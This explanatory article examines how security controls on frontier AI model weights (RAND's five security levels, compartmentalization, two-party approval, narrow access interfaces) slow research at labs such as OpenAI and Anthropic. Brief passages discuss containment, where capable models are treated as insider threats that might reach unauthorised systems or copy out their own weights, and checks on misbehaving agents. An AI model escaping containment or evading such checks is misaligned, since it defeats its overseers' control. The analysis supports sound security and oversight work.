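# How restricting access to model weights slows research at frontier AI labs

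## What is being protected, and what researchers need from it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They keep the weights of their best models secret and guard them with software permissions, sign-off by colleagues, monitoring and separated networks. Researchers in the same labs work with those weights every day, so a control that makes a model harder to steal can also delay or prevent an experiment. Lab staff and outside writers disagree about how much research the labs lose this way and whether the protection is worth it. No public study measures the loss, so the evidence consists of labs' own statements, results from other settings, and estimates by people who know the work.

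### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers called model weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes the resulting weights as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files.

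Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), the American research institute whose report on securing weights supplied the vocabulary for much later work, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and its architecture (the layout the weights fit into), which an expert might infer from the file itself. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

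A model with one trillion weights, each taking up two bytes, fills 2 terabytes. This example is illustrative, since labs rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but RAND also put frontier models in the terabytes. A transfer that large is easier to notice than a page of notes, but a thief may be able to move much less. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits, which shrinks the example to 500 gigabytes. RAND added that a quarter of the weights, or 125 gigabytes here, might already give a thief dangerous capabilities if the model is a "mixture of experts", built from many sub-networks of which only some run at a time. For setting limits on outgoing data, RAND advised assuming that a model is at least ten times smaller than it looks.

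Model weights are of little use if they are kept offline. Customers have to reach the machines that run the model, and, as OpenAI noted, the lab has to place weights on research machines to develop the next model. Other valuable secrets can stay offline permanently, such as the cryptographic keys used to certify the identity of websites and the keys that control cryptocurrency.

### What researchers do with a model

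Using a model always requires some machine to read its weights, but the researcher often does not have to read them. Much of the practical argument about restricting access depends on how often researchers do need to.

Sampling is the easiest use to support without exposing the weights. The researcher sends in text and gets back text, or the probabilities behind it, which is enough for most tests of what a model can do. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning (in which a scoring rule grades the model's answers and training makes the better ones more likely) both change the weights. RAND proposed two narrow functions that would let researchers steer this training without seeing the weights. One takes in text in numerical form, runs it through the model and returns the results of the last layer. The other takes in gradients,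 which express how the error would change if those results changed, and passes them backwards through the model.

Such functions have to stay narrow. Even a function that returns a single weight on request would let a thief extract the weights by calling it a trillion times. RAND warned that an engineer could also extract them through code that accepts any loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error in training. A researcher may want to be able to use any loss function, because inventing new ones is ordinary research.

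Reading internal activations is harder to do through an interface. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output, and interpretability researchers study them to learn how the model reaches its answers. An interface could in principle provide only activations, but RAND observed that popular interpretability and debugging software gives users full access to the weights, which makes it incompatible with every version of the protected interface that RAND considered acceptable. Debugging a training run raises the same problem, because an engineer trying to find out what went wrong may need to inspect any layer and cannot say in advance which. For such work, RAND proposed that researchers either run arbitrary code on a server that releases very little data or use a machine with no network connection in a guarded room.

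A more recent proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a draft written with security staff from several labs. It puts training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability inside "Weight Enclaves", the most closely guarded parts of an already disconnected network. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there. Under this draft, a fine-tuning researcher who could have called an approved function in the 2024 scheme would also have to get new code tested and signed before it touched the model. Most of these restrictions don't apply to work that never touches a protected model, and RAND left research on smaller models out of its weight-security measures altogether.

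### The five security levels

RAND graded security by the attacker it can stop. Each level adds to the measures of the one below.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with little money but good access |
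| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the type of attacker its level is meant to stop, but a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by the type of attacker that level is meant to stop.

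Researchers would hardly notice SL1 and SL2, which consist largely of good passwords, prompt software updates and storing weights on servers instead of laptops. Daily work changes at SL3, because from that level up the lab must guard against its own employees. Employees can read the weights directly only on an isolated machine and can't make private copies for experiments. RAND suggested allowing at most 100 people to run arbitrary code against the weights with limited output, 50 to use the isolated machines and 20 to make copies. Permissions expire and need renewal. Changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people, and sensitive actions wait for a security review, which RAND says "may introduce a significant delay".

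At SL4, the weights are moved to physically separate installations, with no phones or laptops nearby and with hardware that limits the outflow of data. Changes to the code researchers use to access the weights must be visible for at least 24 hours before they take effect. Machines with access can run only approved software. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code, so a lab would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own. The security team can also veto decisions about networks and working environments.

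Under SL5, training and some or all of the research that involves weights take place on a network cut off from the outside world. Researchers must work on it in person and never alone. Even if something breaks, no one may plug in an outside device to fix it.

RAND's report stated that this top level, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. One of its two storage options relied on a tamper-proof device that would hold the weights and allow only inference and fine-tuning, and RAND knew of no existing example. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until a chip processes it and shields it during processing, was not ready for production use on AI chips in 2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. The protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended in part on the host computer's processor, and commercial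 designs were not meant to protect against physical attacks.

The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed most sharply about the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The levels are best read as informed judgements about which measures would stop which attackers, since nobody has tested them against those attackers.

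### How far the labs have got

Little public information exists about which security levels (SLs) frontier labs have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She presented this as her own assessment and said that it was "not publicly stated anywhere". The estimate is now well over a year old.

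The labs' own documents state plans and claims, which are not independent verification. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the companies, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security from roughly SL2 up to roughly SL4 as models grow more capable, with the highest tier reserved for models that do AI research almost without people. Anthropic says it has implemented its own ASL-3 standard, which it describes as strong protection against most attackers. There is less doubt about the top level, SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated Institute for Security and Technology page about the task force, says that current best practice at frontier labs does not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues treat SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029, and want labs to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

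So the heaviest restrictions in the scheme are mostly still proposals, and much of what anyone says about their cost is a forecast.

### Secrets in people's heads, and models that might leave

Besides the weights, a thief might want algorithmic secrets, which are the unpublished methods and design choices behind a model. Stolen weights let a rival use one model at once. A rival that steals a training method must still train its own model, but with enough chips and engineers it can use the method in every model it trains afterwards.

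Algorithmic secrets also need different protection from weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the five levels to these secrets and found that size does not help the defender as it does with weights. An important idea may take only a few sentences to explain, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and memory. A cap on outgoing data could hold back a 2-terabyte file, but it would not stop someone from explaining the idea at a party. The main defence is compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the information their project needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected protecting these secrets to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights, because the restrictions fall on ordinary talk between colleagues. Their experts disagreed mainly about whether the secrets were valuable enough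 to justify the disruption. They argued little about whether the strictest measures were burdensome or whether strong protection was needed.

A lab can protect the two assets at different levels, for instance SL4 for weights and the equivalent of SL2 for methods. Complaints about "security" at a lab may therefore be about rules that have little to do with the weights.

Some weight security controls also serve containment, which means keeping a model from reaching systems it is not authorised to use or copying its own weights elsewhere. Thiergart argued that labs should treat capable models as a new type of insider threat, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote that defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against states. A disconnected network, for example, stops both a spy and a model from sending the weights out. Other measures serve only one purpose. Background checks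 on staff do nothing to contain a model, and a sandbox (a restricted environment in which a model or untrusted code runs) does little to stop an employee who already has permission to copy the weights. When one control serves both purposes, its burden on research cannot be cleanly attributed to weight security alone.

### Five kinds of productivity loss

Productivity loss is research that a security measure prevents a lab from completing in a given period. It takes five forms, some easier to measure than others.

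Waiting is the most visible way that access restrictions slow research. An experiment cannot proceed until a colleague approves it or a review period ends. The delay leaves a record, but a researcher who has something else to do loses less than a day of research for each day of waiting.

Access restrictions make some experiments impossible. An interpretability tool may need access that the rules forbid, or a training run may need two data centres to exchange more data than the rules allow. This loss is easy to miss because researchers soon stop proposing experiments they know the rules would block.

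Compartmentalization reduces the exchange of ideas between teams. A team can repeat another team's failed experiment, or never hear of a result that would have solved its problem. Measuring this loss would require knowing what the teams would have told each other.

Security also takes up staff time. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation, whichever is larger, so a lab of 2,000 would need 100. Researchers also spend time reviewing each other's code or rebuilding tools that no longer pass inspection. A lab can shorten the queue for reviews by adding reviewers, so a lab with short delays may be spending heavily on salaries.

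Safeguards also use computing power. RAND's measures include separate AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, along with automated analysis of activity logs. The chips that do this work are not available for experiments. RAND did not estimate how much computing power these measures would use.

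## Fewer people with access to weights, code and results

Labs require staff to request and renew permission to access model weights. They also limit which employees may see a project's code, documents and results. The permissions slow researchers mostly by making them ask and wait. The limits keep researchers from learning about their colleagues' work, which is much harder to notice than a delay.

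### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company's staff got access to its research supercomputers in June 2024. OpenAI expected the arrangements to change, so this is a historical example. A researcher who wanted to fine-tune an unreleased model, for instance, might have needed access to the storage account that held its weights.

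The researcher first logged in through Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, which checked logins for risk and flagged unusual ones. This would normally take seconds, but someone logging in from a conference hotel might have to prove their identity again.

The researcher then had to choose a role, which is a named bundle of permissions. They looked up the storage account in AccessManager, an internal service, and GPT-4 suggested roles that would give access to it. OpenAI aimed for "least privilege", meaning that people hold only the permissions their task requires, so it wanted to steer staff away from broad roles that unlocked far more. But people need more roles when each one is narrow, so someone whose experiment draws on three storage accounts may have to make three requests where one broad role would have been enough.

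AccessManager then sent the request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Policies could be loose for ordinary resources, but access to weights required approval from more than one person. Waiting for these approvals can take longer than all the other steps combined, and a researcher who picked the wrong role may have to start again.

Even with permission to read the weights, a researcher's experiment could fail to run. Kubernetes, which schedules jobs on the cluster, separately restricted what each job could do and which networks it could reach. A job configured to use more than the standard privileges could fail, and the researcher would then have to rewrite it or ask for an exception.

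Finally, the grant expired after a set period unless the researcher renewed it. Without expiry, people often keep their old permissions when they move to new projects, so an attacker who takes over one account can reach years of accumulated material. OpenAI did not publish how long its grants lasted, but the length greatly affects how much time approvals take. Suppose each member of a ten-person team needs three protected resources for 90 days. The team makes 30 requests with 90-day grants, 90 with 30-day grants, and 390 with 7-day grants. If two approvers each spend five minutes on every request, they spend a total of 5 hours with 90-day grants and 65 hours with 7-day grants. Researchers also have to wait for approval, and the wait is worst when a grant lapses during a run that still has to read the weights.

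OpenAI also allowed exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate, because research can require quick changes to the infrastructure. Its account shows where researchers could lose time, but OpenAI did not publish waiting times or the number of exceptions, so the amount of time lost is unknown.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly combines identity checks with a team that reviews who has access, and it recommends a narrow interface to the model. Such reviews remove permissions that nobody needs any more, but also some that a researcher was about to use. The interface could save more time than any improvement to the request process, because researchers who can work through it don't have to request the weights.

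### An interface in place of the file

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost all uses of AI, even by researchers at the labs, require no direct access to the weights. He was answering people who think that protecting models from states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth it. He pointed out that customers already use models this way. They send text to an API (an interface through which one program uses another) and get text back, and some APIs also let them fine-tune a model without having its weights.

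A lab can offer its own staff the same service with fewer limits. For fine-tuning, a researcher uploads training examples and chooses the settings. The service runs the training on machines that hold the weights, stores the new weights there and returns a name the researcher can use to sample from the new model. The researcher doesn't need approval to access a storage account, and the weights are never copied to their laptop.

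Researchers who can use a model only through an interface can still do prompting, testing and routine fine-tuning as before, and reinforcement learning if the interface accepts new scoring rules. The restriction hinders work on new training methods, much debugging and most interpretability research, unless the lab builds a separate way to do that work.

Brundage gave no figures for "almost all", and the number of uses is a poor measure of how much research depends on direct access. One evaluation can call a model thousands of times, while an engineer may need to inspect the weights only twice in a project, yet those two inspections may decide whether it succeeds. His point does show that most employees could do most of their work without direct access. The lab could still lose a lot of research, and Brundage accepted that cutting the number of people with access makes it harder for some people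 to contribute.

The strictest proposal shows how much the remaining work could suffer. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding in the Weight Enclaves, where code runs with direct access to the most sensitive models. Machine-learning researchers often work by running a few lines, looking at the result and changing something. Because code in an enclave must be tested and signed first, a researcher who made twenty small changes would wait ten hours if each check took half an hour. (The half hour is an illustration, as the draft gives no times.)

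The draft would partly reduce the slowdown by allowing quick prototyping on the rest of the disconnected network, with code that has not passed full human review. AI models could also write and run experiments there, on confined machines with few privileges. A researcher could develop a method on a small model outside the enclave and bring in only the finished code. This works well for bugs that show up in small models, but those that appear only at full scale would still have to be found inside the enclave, one signed change at a time.

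It is also uncertain how secure such interfaces can be. Brundage acknowledged that some public APIs had been designed so badly that outsiders could steal parts of a model, though he considered this a solvable technical problem. Thiergart and colleagues raised the harder problem that someone could extract data by combining several operations, each permitted on its own. They found that current hardware protections could not prevent this. A lab could allow only large, prebuilt operations that it has checked both singly and in combination, but this would leave researchers with fewer operations to work with. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, still lists "minimal, verifiable interfaces for weight access" as a research topic, so a lab that wants a strong interface has to develop some of the technology itself for now.

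### Limiting who sees a project

An interface does not protect methods and results, so labs have to compartmentalize them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary lab where one team has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on a different team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of data. How she gets an answer depends on the lab's security level for such secrets.

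| Level | How Chen gets her answer | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's files | The full recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader | A summary |
| 3 | The owner of the recipe's compartment authorises a transfer, and a cleared researcher writes a summary; software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams | A summary without the techniques or settings |
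| 4 | Two authorised people approve the transfer, and staff re-encrypt the summary for her team's systems | A copy marked as hers; documents she bases on it carry the same export limits |
| 5 | An administrative office passes on her request; two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on removable media | A summary from colleagues whose names she does not know |

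The scenario was written to show how much an attacker would gain at each level, and it gives no waiting times. But Chen needs no one's help at level 1 and depends on at least four other people at level 5. She has to go through the whole process again to ask a follow-up question.

Chen may lose more from missing information than from the delay. From level 2 up, she gets an answer only to the question she thought to ask. If she had read the recipe, she might have noticed that it relies on a property of the data that her team was about to change. She can't ask about this property because she doesn't know it matters, and whoever wrote the summary doesn't know her team's plans. Neither would have any reason to record a delay.

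Compartments also reduce the chances for such discoveries. Sixty researchers who can all talk freely form 1,770 possible pairs. If the lab splits them into six sealed groups of ten, 270 pairs remain, about 85 percent fewer. The loss of research must be far smaller than that, because most pairs would never have had anything useful to say to each other, but the lab has to draw the boundaries before it knows which conversations will matter. Brundage likewise argued that progress may slow with fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem. Teams are also more likely to repeat each other's failed experiments, since researchers mostly learn of failures by word of mouth.

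At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and moving between them requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered this especially difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Level 2 is much milder and relies on managers to share sensitive work only with the teams that need it, but even this departs from the open culture that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described at many organisations.

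### OpenAI's project groups and shared code

The best-known real example is OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025), the newspaper's sources were unnamed people close to OpenAI. Under a policy called "information tenting", only employees cleared for a project could discuss it in shared office space. The policy covered o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, while OpenAI was developing it in 2024. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later refined the approach.

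Press accounts linked OpenAI's tighter security to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a rival model in January 2025. The release may have sped up the tightening, but OpenAI had already limited internal access to o1 to selected staff in 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also dated the start of the effort to that year.

The complaint about "everything or nothing" suggests that OpenAI set access too coarsely. Someone who needed one result from o1 had to join the whole project or do without that result. Finer permissions would help that person but require more decisions about who may see what. The complaint comes from one anonymous source and doesn't show how much work was lost. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and an outsider can't tell whether it would have done so sooner without the access restrictions.

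OpenAI's code was apparently much more open than its project groups. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in late 2026, five people familiar with the company's practices described a single repository, or "monorepo", that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

A shared repository is both useful and risky because it gives everyone who can get into it access to a lot of code. Researchers can reuse a colleague's code, see how another team solved a problem and fix an error once for everybody. If the repository is split up, they have to keep several copies of common tools in sync, or ask for access whenever they trace a bug into another team's code. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material.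 The security company Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers got into the repository in July 2026, after using a model from Anthropic to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the monorepo lacks some of its code and the critical details of its models, including the weights. This addresses the concern that an intruder could copy a model from the repository, but only partly addresses the concern about methods. OpenAI said that "much of" its most sensitive work is held separately, not all of it, and ordinary code can reveal a good deal about how a lab trains its models. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may have restricted access to its most important secrets and still let most employees read a great deal that they did not need.

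In 2023 an outside hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages. According to the company, the hacker reached only the Slack channels open to all employees. Keeping those details in smaller channels would have protected them from the hacker, but also kept them from most of the staff.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, ruled that people should know only what they needed for their own jobs. He thought this improved productivity as well as security. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that it made people "stick to their knitting". But at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular colloquia where the scientific staff discussed problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquia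 but tolerated them, while keeping Los Alamos isolated from the outside world and largely cut off from the project's other sites.

Those barriers between sites nearly caused an accident. At Oak Ridge, the staff who enriched uranium didn't know how little of it could start a chain reaction, particularly when it was dissolved in water. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw that they were storing it dangerously. His colleague Richard Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, which the staff hadn't been told because of secrecy rules.

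Feynman also gave the nearest thing to a measurement in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. He recalled that soldiers running calculating machines had finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, which was nine times as fast. But Feynman was speaking thirty years later, and some of the gain probably came from better organisation, since he had just taken over the group.

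Histories of the Manhattan Project, including Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), describe many such problems, but historians have no agreed estimate of how many months compartmentalization added. The project still built the bombs quickly, and there was no equivalent project without compartmentalization to compare it with. Openness at Los Alamos also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in its theoretical division, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what he learned, though much of it concerned his own work.

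The most useful lesson for AI labs is where to put the boundaries. Los Alamos put most of the people designing the bomb inside one boundary and let them talk to each other. A lab could similarly give a model's data, training and evaluation teams access to each other's work. Dr Chen could then read the recipe, but so could a single spy on any of those teams.

### Strict rules for a few assets

A lab can also limit the slowdown by grading its assets and applying the strictest rules only to the top grade. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets each lab set a capability threshold, and only "covered models" above it need the full protection. The draft also gives every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. These levels are separate from the SL scale. People in the lowest two grades sign a confidentiality agreement and accept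 some monitoring. Those at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel. Custodians also face restrictions after they leave the company. The lab repeats background checks every 18 months at the bottom of the scale and every 13 months at the top.

A contributor to the framework, posting on Hacker News as luiscosio, described labelling assets as well as people. Weights, training data, test sets and the tools AI agents use would each get a label that determined who could access them, where they could run and whether two people had to be present. If this worked as intended, a researcher handling low-sensitivity data would hardly notice the lab's SL5 programme.

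The published draft does not yet deliver that. It requires everywhere that staff can use the disconnected network to be inside a "Red Zone", a shielded area modelled on government facilities for secret intelligence. Only staff with the highest grade, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Read literally, these rules would require a lab to give most of its researchers that grade or pay custodians to escort them all day, even when they are running prototypes on that network, well away from the weights. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft, and Thiergart and colleagues have asked for comments on how to make it workable.

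Grading also depends on someone choosing the right label, often before anyone knows how important a result is. A new training trick may look minor for months, and many employees may already know about it by the time the lab recognises its value. Labelling everything as sensitive from the start avoids that risk, and the people who assign labels have good reason to do so because they can expect blame if a secret leaks, whereas nobody is likely to trace a missed discovery back to a label.

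## Waiting for a second person's approval

Under multi-party approval, a researcher with the right role and a place on the right project still needs at least one other authorised person to consent before an action goes ahead. A thief who takes over one employee's account, or a dishonest employee acting alone, then has to get past a second person. How much this slows research depends mostly on how often people have to ask and how long they wait for an answer.

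### What the second person can check

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published with the release of Claude Opus 4, describes the company's approval process. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification, and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The access expires automatically after a limited period.

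The second person can judge whether the request fits the requester's project and can call to confirm that the requester sent it, but can't see what the requester will do once access begins. Requiring approval works well against someone with a stolen password, who would also need the key and a reason that a colleague would believe. It works less well against an employee who has a legitimate reason to open the weights but secretly plans to copy them. Anthropic put this second case outside the scope of ASL-3, which doesn't cover insiders who already have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

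A proposed code change gives the reviewer more information than a justification does, because they can read every line before approving it. But this takes longer, and a skilled programmer can hide a harmful line in an ordinary-looking change. Experiments are even harder to review, because the reviewer would have to consider the code, data and settings together, and nobody knows the result in advance.

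Anthropic's account of the control includes no waiting times and no rule for nights or emergencies. If approvers work from nine to five on weekdays, a request sent at six on Friday evening waits 63 hours, and requests spread evenly over the week would wait about 15 hours on average. A lab can shorten this by paying approvers to be on call. It can also allow "break-glass" access, where an employee gets in at once, an alarm goes off and someone reviews the action afterwards. This could keep thousands of chips from sitting idle when a training run fails at three in the morning, but it also gives a thief a reason to fake an emergency.

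In May 2025, Anthropic planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but it did not say whether these included ways around two-party approval.

### From opening the weights to running any code

Anthropic describes two-party control only for access to weights. For code, it requires additional reviews of some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. Its model Claude helps with routine reviews, such as minor updates to changes a reviewer has already approved. Anthropic says its measures for code changes improve security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", but it published no figures to support this.

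Anthropic does not list approval for running experiments among its measures, but it describes only a selection of its more than 100 new controls. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to weights needed more than one approver, and it also mentioned no such rule for ordinary experiments. Anthropic later wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible". Outsiders can infer from this that Anthropic could bear the burden, but not how large it was.

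Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a much broader requirement in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*: "multi-key signoff to run any code". He listed it among measures to protect against the most capable states, along with disconnected data centres and offices built for handling state secrets. He did not specify how many people would have to sign or whether "any code" included a three-line test on a small model. He acknowledged that he was not a security specialist and could not say exactly what would be needed.

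Anthropic's researchers need a second person's approval to open the weights, which many of them may never do. Taken literally, Aschenbrenner's rule would require a second person's approval for every experiment.

### How much research a wait costs

Suppose one research cycle takes *c* hours, from changing the code to looking at the result. A share *f* of cycles needs approval, and each approval takes *a* hours. The average cycle then lasts *c* + *fa* hours, of which *fa* hours are waiting, so the share of research time lost is:

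loss = *fa* / (*c* + *fa*)

If a cycle takes eight hours, a quarter of cycles need approval and approval takes four hours, the wait averages one hour per cycle, so the researcher loses one hour in nine, or 11 percent of their time. If a cycle takes only one hour and nothing else changes, the researcher loses one hour in two, or 50 percent.

The table gives the formula's results for more cases, assuming that a quarter of cycles need approval in each. The cases are illustrative because no lab has published its values of *f* and *a*.

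| Length of one cycle | 30-minute approval | 4-hour approval | 16-hour approval (overnight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.5% | 11% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 11% | 50% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 33% | 80% | 94% |

A lab that makes its experiments eight times faster must also make approvals eight times faster, or require an eighth as many, or it will lose a larger percentage of its time to waiting. Much of the speedup would then be lost.

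Aschenbrenner's rule requires approval for every run, so *f* is 1. If each approval takes four hours, the loss is 33 percent for eight-hour cycles and 80 percent for one-hour cycles. Elsewhere in the essay, he used 10 percent as an example of how much security might slow a lab. To keep the loss to 10 percent, approvers would have to answer within 53 minutes for eight-hour cycles and seven minutes for one-hour cycles.

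All of these figures assume that the researcher can do nothing else useful while waiting, which is usually too pessimistic. If a researcher used three quarters of the waiting time well, the losses in the first example would fall from 11 to about 3 percent and from 50 to about 12 percent. Computing power can also move to other work. OpenAI reported that when it restricted its Astra model in August 2026, most of the chips this freed went to experiments on other models. But the other work may be worth less, and a researcher who returns to a problem after four hours has to remember where they were.

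Researchers can also save up five ideas and ask for one approval to test them all. This means fewer requests, but they have to choose all five before seeing the first result, and may waste runs on ideas it would have ruled out.

### Agents that ask faster than people can answer

AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps, shorten the research cycle and run many cycles at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, total agent running time had been below total human working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments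 per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown too.

These figures come from OpenAI, which defines "researchers" broadly to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The 3.1 measures how much work the company hands to agents. As eWeek noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

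OpenAI's ratio still illustrates how an approval rule might scale. At that ratio, a team of ten researchers would have agents running for a combined 248 hours each working day. If each run took one hour and one in four needed approval, the agents would send 62 requests a day. If each review took ten minutes, the team would spend more than ten hours a day on reviews, or about 13 percent of its working time. If every run needed approval, reviews would take 41 hours a day, just over half of the team's working time.

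The delay may matter less with agents than with people, because a researcher whose first agent is waiting can start a second. But the second agent sends its requests to the same reviewers. Once requests arrive faster than reviewers can answer them, the approval time *a* is no longer fixed and grows with the queue. After that, adding agents or making them faster doesn't speed up the experiments that need approval.

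When an agent makes a request, it is less obvious who the second person should be. If the researcher who started the agent approves the request, the lab has a check on a misbehaving agent but none on a dishonest researcher. Guarding against both takes another employee. Approval by the researcher may add little work, since researchers already have to step in often. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Another employee, however, would have to learn what the agent was doing before judging the request.

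*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a company's reviewers could not keep up. In June 2025 the company, an unnamed mid-sized software business, told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. It measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting them. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

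The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to about 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

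Among accepted changes that a human reviewer commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first draft to acceptance at the worst point, up from about 63 hours before the surge. In 2026 that threshold was still about 73 hours. The company's overall times recovered because more changes were accepted without such comments. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also spent about 20 percent longer in review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

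The study covers one company, whose reviewers were looking for bugs rather than theft. Its comparison of AI-written changes with other changes shows only a correlation, because the developers chose when to use AI. The study also found no rise in the share of changes that the company later had to undo, and so no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That result would be less reassuring for a lab, which can undo a bad code change but can't get back a stolen copy of its weights. Still, the study suggests that a lab with too few reviewers may not slow down at all, because its staff may approve requests without reading them properly. The lab would then lose most of the protection.

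### Does it matter who approves?

The best-known figures on approval and speed come from *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). For that report, DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who build and run software. DORA sorted their teams into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes caused failures and how fast the team recovered. Elite performers, 20 percent of the total, got a finished change to users in less than a day. Low performers, 12 percent, took between one and six months.

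In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that this formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It attributed this to slow approvals leading teams to release changes less often and in bigger batches, which fail more. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

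A survey like DORA's can't establish its conclusion that outside approval harms performance. DORA itself observed that organisations often add approvals after something has gone wrong, so poor performance may have caused some of the approvals. Large organisations tend to have more formal procedures and may also be slow for other reasons. The respondents were also describing their own workplaces. The 2.6 figure refers to the chance of being in the slowest group, so nobody can convert it into hours of lost research.

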